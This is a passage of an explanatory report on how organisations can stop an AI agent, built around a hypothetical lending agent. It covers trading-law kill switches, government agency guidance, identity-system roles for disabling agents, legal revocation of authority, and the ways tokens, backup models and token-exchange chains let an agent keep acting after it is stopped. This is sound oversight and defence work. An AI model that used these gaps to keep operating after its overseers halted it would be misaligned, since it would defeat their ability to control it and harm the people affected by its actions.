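| Trace each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client | Give the agent its own identity and record who answers for it | Well |
| Keep compliance staff in contact with whoever can use the kill functionality | Make sure credit officers can reach the administrator at any hour | Well |
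| Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions | Pause the agent after a set number or value of loans | Well for sudden surges, badly for loans that are wrong one at a time |
| Shut down without disorderly trading | Stop without stranding borrowers halfway | In principle, though the lender has to work out what its borrowers need |
| Let the exchange cancel a member's orders | None | Not at all |

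The last row shows the most serious difference. Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue, such as an exchange, to have its own kill functionality. The exchange can cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. A firm whose systems have frozen can therefore phone the exchange and have staff there cancel its orders.

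The lender has no equivalent operator it can phone to stop its lending agent. The credit bureau can refuse the agent's requests for reports, but it can't stop a payment. The payment provider can block transfers, but it can't stop letters going out through the mail system. If the lender loses control of its own harness, it has to contact each operator separately, and each will have its own procedure for checking that the caller is from the lender. None of these operators has a duty like the one in Article 18.

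An exchange also has the advantage of receiving only orders. Each order has a price, a size and a known status, so software can cancel a million of them with one command. An agent's actions include emails, database changes and payments. Some can be reversed for a few minutes and others not at all, and no single command works on all of them.

Trading law offers one arrangement that an organisation could copy. Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's own trading code. The broker must make sure that these orders always pass through controls that only the broker can set, and it must be able to stop them. A lender could likewise make the agent send every request through a single gateway that the lender controls. Closing the gateway would then stop the agent's requests, but only if the agent held no credential that worked without it.

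Trading errors are also easier to measure. A computer can detect within seconds that an account with a $2 million limit holds a position of several billion dollars. When the lender's sub-agent misreads payslips, each loan looks normal and the daily total may not change. The five-second alert in the EU rules would help little, because nobody could say in advance which number should trigger it. A limit on loans per hour would catch an agent that suddenly approved thousands, but not one that approved the wrong people at a normal rate.

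EU firms must monitor their algorithms in real time while the algorithms are sending orders, and a firm can choose to trade only when its staff are at work. After the loss in October 2011, Knight restricted the system involved to market hours. The lender could similarly restrict its agent to working hours, but it would lose the overnight processing that was part of the reason for having an agent.

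### What official guidance recommends for agents

The trading rules don't apply to a lender whose agent only makes loans. Most official material specifically about stopping AI agents is advice. Ignoring that advice breaks no law, although a court or regulator might later use it as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) on 1 May 2026. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. A lender that followed this advice would not run the lending agent in its present form, because the agent reads people's financial records and releases money without approval.

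For agents that organisations do run, the agencies recommend that people approve certain decisions beforehand, be able to monitor and interrupt the agent while it works, and be able to audit and reverse its actions afterwards. The agent should not carry out high-impact actions without approval, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions count as high-impact. If the agent made that choice, it could avoid the approval step by classifying a payment as routine.

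The agencies also want agents to fail safe by default, stopping and referring the matter to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. This is useful, but it works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. A sub-agent that misreads a payslip with high confidence will carry on. The guidance also includes stops that do not rely on the agent's judgement, such as anomaly detection that pauses the agent, rules that automatically restrict its permissions after unexpected behaviour, and limits that interrupt long-running tasks. These stops are closer to the automatic limits in trading law than the fail-safe default is.

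The agencies go into more detail on identity than the AI Act does. They say each agent should have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a trusted registry of agents, refuse any agent or key not in it, and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. If every system checked the registry, removing an agent's entry would make them all refuse that agent. This would partly make up for the lender's lack of an exchange, but only within the lender's own systems, because the credit bureau has no reason to check the lender's registry.

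With a separate identity for each agent, an organisation can trace an action to an agent and know what to stop, but it can't tell from the identity alone who or what caused the action. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record the actions under a trusted agent's name.

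The joint guidance recommends testing procedures for containing a compromised agent, but it does not expressly recommend an emergency shutdown. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, did so on 20 August 2026. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency advised organisations to keep an emergency shutdown capability so they can rapidly "pull the plug" if an agent behaves unexpectedly. A summary in MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) also lists keeping the ability to shut agents down among the NCSC's recommendations.

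Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that, for higher-risk activity, the NCSC also recommends naming who is responsible for the agent's operations, monitoring it in real time and being able to intervene. The NCSC tells organisations to count API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys (which give remote access to servers) and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the range of damage it could do. An agent that loses its API key may still have an open session.

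The NCSC allows more autonomy than Spain's AESIA, which usually recommends a human in the loop. According to DIGIT, the NCSC also provides for a human on the loop and for systems that run without human review, depending on the consequences of unexpected behaviour. The responsible party can be a named individual or a group. A group can more easily provide cover around the clock, but each member may assume that someone else will act.

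New Business published advice, apparently a reprint of an NCSC blog post from May, that deals more directly with who has power over an agent. Before connecting an agent to real systems or data, an organisation should be clear about who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and "who can stop it". The people responsible should also have the power and the incentive to intervene. The incentive is easy to overlook. If the head of lending earns a bonus based on the number of loans, she has a reason to wait another hour before stopping the agent, even if she has the access rights to stop it.

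The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends that public agencies use kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, so that they can halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state. Decommissioning is included because a retired agent may still have working access, and an old credential can allow part of it to start again months later.

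American financial supervisors offer less help on this point. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, suggests in its 2026 oversight report that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to track what AI agents do, but the report creates no new legal requirements. SR 26-2, supervisory guidance for US banks, excludes agentic AI, so it gives a bank that wants to run the lending agent no standard for stopping it. The bank would be unwise to treat that omission as permission, because the SEC found a duty to plan for disconnection in a rule about managing risk.

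### A government's power to shut down a model

All of these rules and recommendations concern an organisation's ability to stop software that it runs itself. Some American proposals instead concern a government's power to have an AI model shut down. They include the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill with thresholds for when it applies and a graded series of orders, as well as related bills from September and an executive order in California.

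Shutting down a model does not necessarily halt the agent that uses it. If a government ordered the developer of the lending agent's model to shut the model down, the harness would get no reply the next time it called the model. The agent would make no new decisions, but its credentials would still work and payments already in the queue could still go out. If the lender had set up a backup model, the harness might switch to it within seconds and continue lending.

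A government shutdown of the model would also affect every other organisation using it, including those whose agents were working properly. A hospital's scheduling agent could stop at the same moment as the lender's, without either organisation having chosen the time or prepared a safe state. This gives deployers reason to plan for a government shutdown as they would for any other sudden loss of a supplier.

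A deployer's own stop is much narrower. When the lender halts its agent, the model keeps running for everyone else, and no government has to agree that the problem is serious enough. Most faults in a lending agent, including the sub-agent's misreading of payslips, would fall far short of justifying a national order. Even if a government could shut down the model, the lender would still need someone who could stop the agent quickly.

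## Who should hold the power to stop the agent?

The lender probably has someone it calls the agent's owner, and it is easy to assume that this person can stop it. But the title can cover four separate things. An owner may answer for the agent, so that the board or a regulator will ask her to explain what it did. She may know what it does, well enough to tell a fault from an unusual but correct decision. She may have permission to stop it, and she may have the access rights to do so. At the lender, any one of these can be missing while the others are in place:

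- An engineer built the agent, understands it, and has both permission and administrator rights to stop it. Nobody answers for it, because the heads of lending and IT each think it belongs to the other. He could stop it in a minute, but watching it isn't his job and he is the last to hear about bad loans.
- A new head of lending answers for the agent, and has written permission to stop it and a control that works. She has never read its decisions. When an officer reports strange refusals, she can't judge whether they are strange, so she asks for a report.
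- The manager of the automation team answers for the agent, knows it well and has the access rights. Company policy lets only the credit committee suspend lending, and the committee meets on Thursdays.
- A senior credit officer answers for the agent's decisions, knows which payslips it misreads, and has permission to stop it. The console rejects her login.

An administrator can grant access rights in minutes and the board can give permission in a sentence, but a person may need weeks of reading the agent's decisions to learn to recognize a fault. It therefore makes sense to give permission to stop the agent, and a working control, to the people who already know it, who at the lender are the credit officers. The head of lending can still answer for the agent, because that can wait until the next morning.

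### How identity systems record the person behind the agent

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between an owner and a sponsor in Entra Agent ID, the part of its directory service for AI agents. The owner is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials. The sponsor is a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. An agent can also have a manager, who can request access for it but can't disable or delete it.

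Only the sponsor is compulsory. If an employee creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Entra normally makes that employee the sponsor. It makes an exception for administrators, who could otherwise end up responsible for many agents they know little about. According to Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026), people should be able to find out quickly and reliably from the directory who is responsible for an agent.

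The sponsor can also disable the agent from her account page. This blocks users from the agent and stops Entra from issuing tokens to it, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), part of a public record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Disabling the agent this way is a form of revocation, so it may not halt the agent.

Microsoft's earlier wording let sponsors enable agents as well as disable them. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from the same record, shows that Microsoft changed this in September. A sponsor can still disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can turn it back on. This suits the lender quite well, because a business person can stop the agent at once and someone technical has to look at it before it restarts. The drawback is that a sponsor who disables the agent by mistake needs an owner or administrator to restart it, and since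 owners are optional, there may be only an administrator to ask.

An Entra owner can also be software. Because owners can re-enable agents, an automated owner could in principle restart an agent that a sponsor had just disabled. The lender should check for automated owners and for which object the sponsor is attached to. If the agent has a user account with a mailbox, a person recorded only as the sponsor of that account can't disable anything.

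Okta, which sells a competing identity service, assigns the power differently. *Manage AI agents* describes the owner as the "designated point of accountability", who certifies the agent's intended use and oversees its compliance, while super admins do the technical set-up. *Add AI agents manually* calls owners optional, although elsewhere Okta lists adding them as a step in activating an agent. Neither description of the owner mentions a power to disable the agent.

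The power to stop an agent belongs to administrators. To use what Okta calls a kill switch, an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. Okta lets an "AI agent admin" update and delete agents, but only view applications and authorization servers. Someone with just that role could apparently disable the agent's record but would need a colleague to disable the application and the server.

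| Role | Can disable the agent | Can turn it back on |
|---|---|---|
| Entra sponsor | Yes | No |
| Entra owner | Yes | Yes |
| Entra manager | No | No |
| Entra Agent ID Administrator | Yes | Yes |
| Okta owner | Apparently only with an administrator's role as well | The same |
| Okta AI agent admin | The record, but apparently not the linked application or the authorization server | The same |
| Okta super admin | Yes | Yes |

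An Entra sponsor is therefore accountable for the agent and can disable it, whereas an Okta owner may only be accountable for it. Neither role proves that its holder knows the agent or that the employer has permitted her to stop it, so the lender has to record both itself.

### When that person leaves

In Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, Microsoft calls an agent orphaned when its owner has left or changed roles and nobody manages its settings. An administrator can assign a new owner. For Entra, Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that sponsorship transfers automatically to the sponsor's manager. However, Microsoft also lists this transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow, so the lender should test whether it happens automatically in its own directory before relying on it.

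Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that unless the organisation has set up notifications, nobody learns of an automatic transfer of sponsorship, and the agent keeps running with the same permissions. Suppose the head of lending resigns and her sponsorship passes to the chief operating officer. The directory now lists him as the sponsor who answers for the agent and can disable it, but he has never seen it work and doesn't know he can disable it.

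The manager would learn about the control from an email, but not how the agent works. A deputy who already works with the agent would be a better successor. SailPoint's *Managing AI Agents*, from another identity company, describes a similar arrangement. Each agent has a primary owner and up to ten additional owners. If the primary owner leaves, ownership passes to the first additional owner who is still active, or to the primary owner's manager if there are no additional owners. If there is no manager either, the agent has no owner until someone adds one manually. Okta recommends at least two owners and allows up to five individuals or a group with two or more members.

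The list of deputies needs to be kept up to date. SailPoint removes people from it when their identities become inactive, but a deputy who moved to marketing two years ago still has an active identity and may be next in line.

### When the principal is asleep

The lending agent runs overnight, while the head of lending is off work. Suppose only she can order a stop, and at 11 p.m. the agent starts releasing one bad £5,000 loan every ten minutes, as in the earlier example. By 7 a.m. it has released 48 of them, worth £240,000.

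Deputies help less at night, when each person is more likely to miss a call. If three people each answer nine calls in ten, and their absences are unrelated, all three will miss only one call in a thousand, but if each answers only half the calls at night, all three will miss one in eight. Night cover therefore needs an on-call duty, with someone who has agreed to answer and has a laptop with working access. With five people on the rota, each is on call one week in five. The lender has to pay them for being on call and train five people where it might have trained one.

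The officer on call may still lose an hour if she needs approval. Whether she should have a right to stop the agent without it depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the agent is really faulty, the loss *L* from waiting if it is, and the cost *C* of a stop. Stopping is cheaper on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose the officer notices odd approvals at midnight. Waiting until seven could cost up to £210,000, while stopping the agent costs £6,000 in delayed loans and staff time. She should therefore stop it if she thinks the chance of a fault is above about 3 percent. The lender would save money even if nine out of ten of her stops were needless. It would have to accept those nine without blaming her, because an officer who expects a reprimand will phone the head of lending anyway.

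The head of lending can also make some decisions before she goes to bed. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a person who sets the prices for buying and selling shares is responsible for the trades that follow. They want the person responsible for an agent to decide in advance what it may do, in clauses that software checks before each act. These checks work at any hour, but only for problems that person thought of. In an example they take from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, an agent runs an online business profitably by dubious means. A spending limit and a list of approved counterparties would not stop it from misleading customers about prices.

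### Shared agents and divided control

Suppose the lender's mortgage and debt collection departments start using the same agent as consumer lending to read payslips. If the mortgage team sees an error and stops the agent, consumer lending stops too. One solution is to give each department its own agent identity, made from a common blueprint. In Entra, an administrator can disable one identity, or disable the blueprint and block all the identities made from it. Each department's sponsor can then stop that department's agent, and a central administrator can stop all three. However, the lender has more identities and sponsors to keep up to date, and departments still need the central administrator when the fault is in a part the agents share.

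If the departments have to share one identity, any one of them could have the right to stop the agent, and all of them would have to agree before it restarts. The most cautious department would then decide how often the agent runs for everyone. That is a nuisance, but it is probably better than making the mortgage team wait for two other departments to agree while errors go out.

Fewer people should have the power to block every agent in the organisation at once. Microsoft offers this option too, but warns that using it can break existing agents, degrade Microsoft's own products, and push teams towards service accounts that are harder to see.

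Control is also divided when the agent runs outside the organisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open source projects, and concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are safe. For instance, deleting an agent in Okta doesn't delete it in the provider's application. If the agent came into Okta from that application, the administrator can't delete it in Okta, according to Okta's *Update AI agents*.

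Suppose the lending agent's harness belongs to a vendor that rents machines from a cloud host. The lender can disable the agent's identity in its own directory, but only the vendor can shut down the harness, and the cloud host will take instructions from the vendor, its customer. So the lender's contract with the vendor must name the people whose stop orders the vendor must obey, give a phone number that someone answers at any hour, and specify how the vendor checks who is calling. The vendor will charge for answering the phone at night. Checking the caller's identity will add minutes to every stop, and an impostor who passes the check could shut down the lender's business.

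The vendor will probably also want the power to stop the agent without the lender's consent, because it may see the same fault at another customer first. This could save the lender a lot of money, but the lender would no longer choose when the agent stops and would need a plan for borrowers who are halfway through a loan.

### When the principal is paid to keep it running

A bonus based on loan numbers gives the head of lending a reason to delay stopping the agent. The lender could weaken that incentive by subtracting bad loans from her bonus, but borrowers may take months to default and she has to decide tonight whether to stop it. More directly, the lender could give an equal right to stop the agent to someone in the risk department whose pay doesn't depend on loan numbers. But that person loses nothing while the agent is off and may stop it too readily.

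The same conflict affects the restart. If the head of lending can turn the agent back on alone, a stop by the risk department may last only a few minutes. Entra leaves restarts to owners and administrators, who are mostly technical staff and may turn the agent back on because she asks. The lender would have to add its own rule that someone from the risk department must agree first. That would make outages longer, including those caused by a false alarm.

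### How a principal ends an agent's authority in law

Under the common law of agency, a principal gives another person, the agent, authority to deal with third parties. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces an influential summary of the American rules. A principal can end an agent's actual authority by making the revocation known to the agent. That authority also ends when the agent learns that an individual principal has died, or when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree.

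Some states have similar rules in statute. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), revocation ends the agency for everyone who has notice of it. The rule doesn't apply to an agency coupled with an interest, where the agent has their own stake in the matter, such as a creditor who holds a power to sell the debtor's property as security.

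Notice matters because third parties may not know that anything has changed. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent has apparent authority if its principal has led others to believe it has authority, and that the principal is responsible for managing that apparent authority. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 English case. A man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he still had to pay a trader who had dealt with the agent before and didn't know about the change.

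Agency law fits software badly. The textbook author Kleinberger (2011) states that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, and Blycha and colleagues take the same view of AI agents. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as discretion and loyalty, and shows that the usual solutions work only to a limited extent for them.

A human broker who receives a letter of revocation knows that she should stop, and she may be liable if she carries on. But a lending agent's harness will keep sending payments until someone changes the harness or the agent's access, even if the board has signed a revocation. A sole trader's agent could keep placing orders for weeks after the trader dies.

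The rules about third parties are a better guide, because organisations generally can't blame their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If the lending agent emails an approval after the head of lending has ordered a stop, the couple who receive it can't know about the order, and the lender should expect them to insist that it honour the approval.

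### Revoking one instrument to cancel every credential

Blycha and colleagues want the legal act and the technical act to happen together. In their design, a registry ties each agent to an identified legal person. Contracts paired with code set out what the agent may do, and a checking component called a legal interlock tests each act against them before it goes ahead. Revocation then works as follows:

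1. The accountable principal orders it, or another event that the contract lists, such as a breach, triggers it.
2. The control system applies the revocation to the agent's record and sends it to the agent's interlock, which refuses any further act.
3. Every credential derived from the revoked record becomes invalid, including those of sub-agents.
4. The interlocks of other organisations receive the revocation and refuse the agent as well.
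5. A log records when the authority ended in law and when the agent actually stopped, so that anyone can measure the gap.

A counterparty that misses the revocation message will accept the old credential until it expires. If credentials last an hour and the principal revokes one after ten minutes, that counterparty could accept it for another 50 minutes. The contract can specify who bears the losses from that period.

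For the lender, this would give one person both the permission and the ability to stop the agent, which its job titles keep apart. The person with legal authority over the agent would give one order, without having to find whoever administers each credential. But the revocation wouldn't cancel the lending agent's key for the credit bureau, because that key comes from the bureau, not from any instrument of the lender's. The bureau would have to join the scheme. The third step also relies on verifying a chain of delegation through several agents, and Otsuka and colleagues found in April that no deployed standard could do this.

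The contract could delay a stop, because the design enforces any agreed notice or remedy period before a revocation takes effect. A week's notice may be reasonable when two companies end a business relationship, but it would be disastrous while an agent was releasing bad loans. The lender would need a clause allowing immediate revocation in an emergency. If stopping the agent completely would itself cause serious losses, the proposal allows the principal to limit what the agent may do rather than stop it.

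An entry in the registry would count as notice to people outside the contract only if new legislation provided for it. The design is also untested, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. An organisation deploying an agent now can't rely on the design, but it could copy the idea of recording who may revoke the agent's authority and when they revoke it.

### One named person or a staffed function

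Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to "natural persons". On a narrow reading, the lender must be able to identify particular people, because only individuals have competence and training. On a wider reading, it can assign oversight to a post or a shift, as long as whoever fills it meets the conditions. Under either reading, the lender can have several overseers but cannot assign oversight to another AI agent or to the vendor as a company.

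The NCSC accepts a group in place of a named individual, which could mean either a group whose members the lender has named or just a team name, such as "Credit Operations". If the lender gives only a team name, there might be no one on the team who knows the job is theirs.

In Entra, the lender would face this choice when setting up a group as sponsor. Someone can pick the members one by one, or a dynamic group can include everyone who matches a rule, such as having the job title "credit officer". A dynamic group updates as people join and leave, but a rule about job titles doesn't check whether anyone has had training, so it would be weak evidence of competence under Article 26(2). According to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, a change in a dynamic group can take up to 24 hours to take effect, so a new officer could be unable to use the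 control on her first night on duty.

A single named person is easy to find in the records and knows she is responsible for the agent, but she is unavailable when she is asleep or on holiday, and she will eventually resign. A staffed function avoids those gaps, but everyone in it can end up waiting for someone else to act. It works best for the lender to make one person accountable for the agent, because two could each blame the other, and to let several people stop it, as long as each can act alone and one of them is always on duty.

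At the lender, the head of lending would answer for the agent. Five trained credit officers, listed by name and recorded as sponsors, would share the on-call rota. Any one of them could stop the agent without asking permission, but restarting it would require both an owner in IT and someone from risk. A firm with three employees can't staff this, and would do better to run its agent only while one of them is at work.

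## Does revoking the agent's credentials stop it?

Revoking the lending agent's credentials stops it from getting new access but doesn't necessarily end the access it already has, because many systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it. Depending on the system, the agent may lose access within seconds, after an hour or after a day.

### One payment, from login to tool call

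At 2 p.m. the lending agent approves a loan and has to release £5,000. This takes four steps:

1. The harness logs in to the lender's authorization server and proves the agent's identity with a private key.
2. The server issues an access token for the payment system, valid for 60 minutes.
3. The model requests the payment, and the harness sends the request to the payment system with the token attached.
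4. The payment system checks the token, accepts the request and passes the payment to the bank.

The agent needs other tokens for its other systems. In Entra, each token is for one resource only, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*. For the credit bureau, the harness skips the first two steps and sends an API key instead.

An administrator can cut the agent off at several points, and each leaves something working.

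| What the administrator cuts | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity or private key | New tokens for every system that relies on the lender's authorization server | Tokens the harness already holds, and the bureau's API key |
| One token, at the authorization server | Requests to systems that check tokens with that server | Requests to systems that don't, and new tokens |
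| The agent's access, at the payment system itself | Payments, from the next request | Credit reports, letters and everything else |
| The API key, at the credit bureau | Credit reports | Payments and letters |
| Any of these, after the payment system has accepted the request | Later requests | The payment it has accepted |

Disabling an agent's identity may leave its key intact. According to Okta's *AI agents*, an inactive agent can't authenticate or connect to resources, but deactivating it doesn't affect its credentials. A stolen private key will therefore work again as soon as an administrator reactivates the agent. Okta also lets administrators deactivate a public key only if the agent has at least two, so if the agent has only one, an administrator would have to add a new key before retiring the stolen one.

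The agent may also reach a system through an intermediary. Many agents call their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. South notes that MCP doesn't fully standardise how such a server logs in to the system behind it, so developers often build their own login method. If the lender's tool server uses its own account for the mail system, the administrator has to block the agent at the tool server, because the agent has no account on the mail system to block.

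### How the receiving system checks a credential

The credit bureau issued the API key and would normally look it up on each request, so the next request fails once the bureau deletes the key. An API key that never expires can be quicker to revoke than a token that lasts an hour. The delay comes earlier, while someone at the lender works out which key the agent uses and gets the bureau to delete it. If six agents share the key, the lender can stop all six at once or give the other five new keys first. If each new key takes ten minutes to set up, the second option leaves the faulty agent with access for another 50 minutes.

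An access token is often a signed document called a JSON Web Token. The payment system can check it without contacting the authorization server, by verifying the signature with the server's public key and reading the expiry time and permissions from the token itself. Entra's tokens work this way. Security firm ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that an access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens.

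Refresh tokens matter mainly for delegated work. Revoking one stops the client from obtaining new access tokens but doesn't affect those it already has. The lending agent's overnight queue doesn't normally need a refresh token, because an agent that logs in as itself can present its own credential again. If an administrator revoked every refresh token at the lender, the work that loan officers delegated to the agent would end within an hour or so, but the overnight queue would keep running.

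OAuth's Token Introspection standard lets the payment system check a token with its issuer. The payment system sends the token to the authorization server, which replies that it is active or inactive, so a revocation takes effect on the next request. Systems have to check opaque tokens this way, because an opaque token is a string that means nothing without the server's records. If the payment system stores each reply for, say, 30 seconds to reduce traffic, it may accept a revoked token for up to 30 seconds. Entra doesn't support introspection because, according to ERNW, Microsoft considers an extra message for every request too much overhead.

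Another OAuth standard, Token Revocation, lets a client ask the authorization server that issued a token to cancel it. Only that server receives the request, so the cancellation has no effect on systems that check tokens offline. An Internet-Draft proposed a list of revoked tokens that those systems could download regularly, but the draft expired without becoming a standard.

### How long access outlasts revocation

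Let *L* be the lifetime of a token that the payment system checks offline. If an administrator disables the agent just after the server issues the token, the agent can use it for almost the whole of *L*. If the token is about to expire, access ends almost immediately. An administrator is equally likely to act at any moment in between, so on average half the lifetime remains:

longest remaining access = *L*

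average remaining access = *L* / 2

At *r* calls a minute, the agent can make up to *rL* more calls, or *rL*/2 on average. The same arithmetic works for a cached introspection reply, with the time in the cache as *L*. At two calls a minute, the results are:

| How the system checks | Longest access | Average access | Most calls | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 120 | 60 |
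| Offline, 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| With the issuer, reply cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 1 | 0.5 |

If the agent releases one bad £5,000 loan every ten minutes, a 60-minute token allows up to six more loans, worth £30,000 in total. A five-minute token allows at most one.

The averages are for a single token, but the lending agent might hold four, for the payment system, the mail system, a customer database and a document store. If the server issued them at unrelated times, the average wait until the last of *k* tokens expires is *kL*/(*k* + 1), or 48 minutes for four 60-minute tokens. Some clients also renew tokens early, so they never hold one that is close to expiring, and the average wait is longer.

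### What short lifetimes cost

The obvious remedy is to shorten *L*. Okta allows access tokens as short as five minutes, and plans to go lower for agents.

Shorter-lived tokens mean more requests to the authorization server. With four systems, one copy of the lending agent needs 96 tokens a day if each lasts 60 minutes, and 1,152 if each lasts five. A server could easily handle this for one copy, but an organisation may have thousands running.

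Shorter token lifetimes also make the agent more dependent on the server. If the server fails for ten minutes, about one in six agents with 60-minute tokens will need a new token during the outage, compared with all agents with five-minute tokens. The lender could then accidentally stop all its agents, perhaps with borrowers halfway through a loan. Even without an outage, a task can last longer than its first token, and if the renewal fails, the agent will leave the task unfinished.

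Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes for its users and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. In Okta, changing the lifetime affects every client of the same authorization server, so a lender that wanted five-minute tokens for its agent would be better off giving the agent its own server.

Checking every request with the issuer makes the agent even more dependent on the server. The 30-second cache would hardly reduce the load from the lending agent, because at two evenly spaced calls a minute, each cached reply expires just as the next call arrives. The payment system might as well check every call from such a slow agent, which would mean 2,880 checks a day.

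### Pushed security events

An issuer can also notify the systems that accept its tokens when it revokes access. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for these messages, and a profile of it, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as the revocation of a session. A system that receives such an event can refuse a token before it expires, without contacting the issuer on every request.

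Microsoft based its continuous access evaluation on this profile. When an administrator revokes a user's access, Entra sends an event to services such as the Exchange mail system. The next time the client presents its token, Exchange rejects it and returns a challenge. A client that supports this feature then discards the token and goes back to Entra, which evaluates the account again.

Microsoft warns that events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. ERNW measured the delay by triggering events and sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, a common interface to many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. These figures are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service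 and event.

Few systems receive the events. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft resources and found support in 33 of them, or about 4.5 percent. It found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Even where a service supports the feature, it works only if the client requests a compatible token each time, and ERNW saw Microsoft's own applications request ordinary ones. There is no public interface through which other companies' services could receive Entra's events, so the lender's payment provider can't receive them.

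ERNW's tests used people's accounts. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature works for software identities only on requests to Microsoft Graph. The developer has to opt in, and the feature excludes managed identities, whose credentials Azure manages.

At best, disabling the lending agent's identity would quickly stop only some of its actions. If the agent sends its letters through Microsoft Graph and its developer has opted in, the letters should stop within minutes. Its token for the payment system would keep working for up to an hour, so the agent could still release money to people during that time without being able to write to them about it.

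How quickly access ends also depends on the type of event. For software identities, Microsoft lists disabling the identity, deleting it, and a high risk rating as events that end access quickly. Removing a permission or a group membership is not on the list, so taking away only an agent's right to read payslips may take effect more slowly than disabling the whole identity. For users' accounts, Microsoft says changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange.

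Pushed events also come with longer tokens. Microsoft reasons that a token needn't expire quickly if Entra can cancel it at any time, and lets users' tokens last up to 28 hours. For software identities the figure is 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*. If an event fails to take effect, a 24-hour token has 12 hours left on average, compared with 30 minutes for an ordinary token. Suppose that events take five minutes when they work, and that they work with probability *q*. Opting in then reduces the average remaining access, in minutes, only if

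5*q* + 720(1 − *q*) < 30, or *q* > 0.965

Events would have to work more than 96.5 percent of the time. They may well do so for Microsoft Graph, but nobody has published enough measurements to show it.

There is at least one report of a failure. *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, on michev.info, describes an undated test on Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for trying out Graph. The tester deleted the tool's identity but could still make requests for up to 24 hours after Entra had issued the token. This may be because Microsoft supports continuous access evaluation for applications that an organisation builds for its own use, and Graph Explorer is not one of them. Even so, an administrator who deleted the identity would have believed its access was gone.

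An administrator can bring the token lifetime for users back down to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often they must sign in, as ERNW confirmed. Microsoft says this control doesn't apply to agent identities. An agent's developer can avoid the long-lived tokens by not opting in, but this also means losing the pushed events.

### Sub-agents and token exchange

The lending agent's sub-agent needs access to the document store where applicants upload their payslips. Under another OAuth standard, Token Exchange, the agent can send its own token to the authorization server and receive a new one for the sub-agent, ideally with fewer permissions. The exchange is a one-time event under the standard, and whether revoking the original token also revokes the new one depends on the implementation.

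This can extend access well beyond *L*. Suppose that every exchange grants a fresh 60 minutes and that the server doesn't check for revocation:

- At 9:00 the server issues a token to the lending agent. At 9:01 an administrator revokes it.
- At 9:59 the agent exchanges it for a sub-agent's token, which expires at 10:59.
- At 10:58 the sub-agent exchanges its token for another one, for a second sub-agent. This expires at 11:58.

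The agents have kept their access for almost three hours after the revocation. In general, a chain of *n* tokens can last up to *nL*. Three 60-minute tokens allow up to 360 calls at two calls a minute, even if the agents use only one token at a time. Unless the server limits the number of tokens, the chain could continue indefinitely. A scheduler that starts a new sub-agent for each batch of applications would be enough to cause this, even if no agent tries to avoid being stopped.

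The server can prevent this by capping the new token's expiry at that of its parent:

expiry of new token = the earlier of (time of exchange + *L*) and (expiry of parent token)

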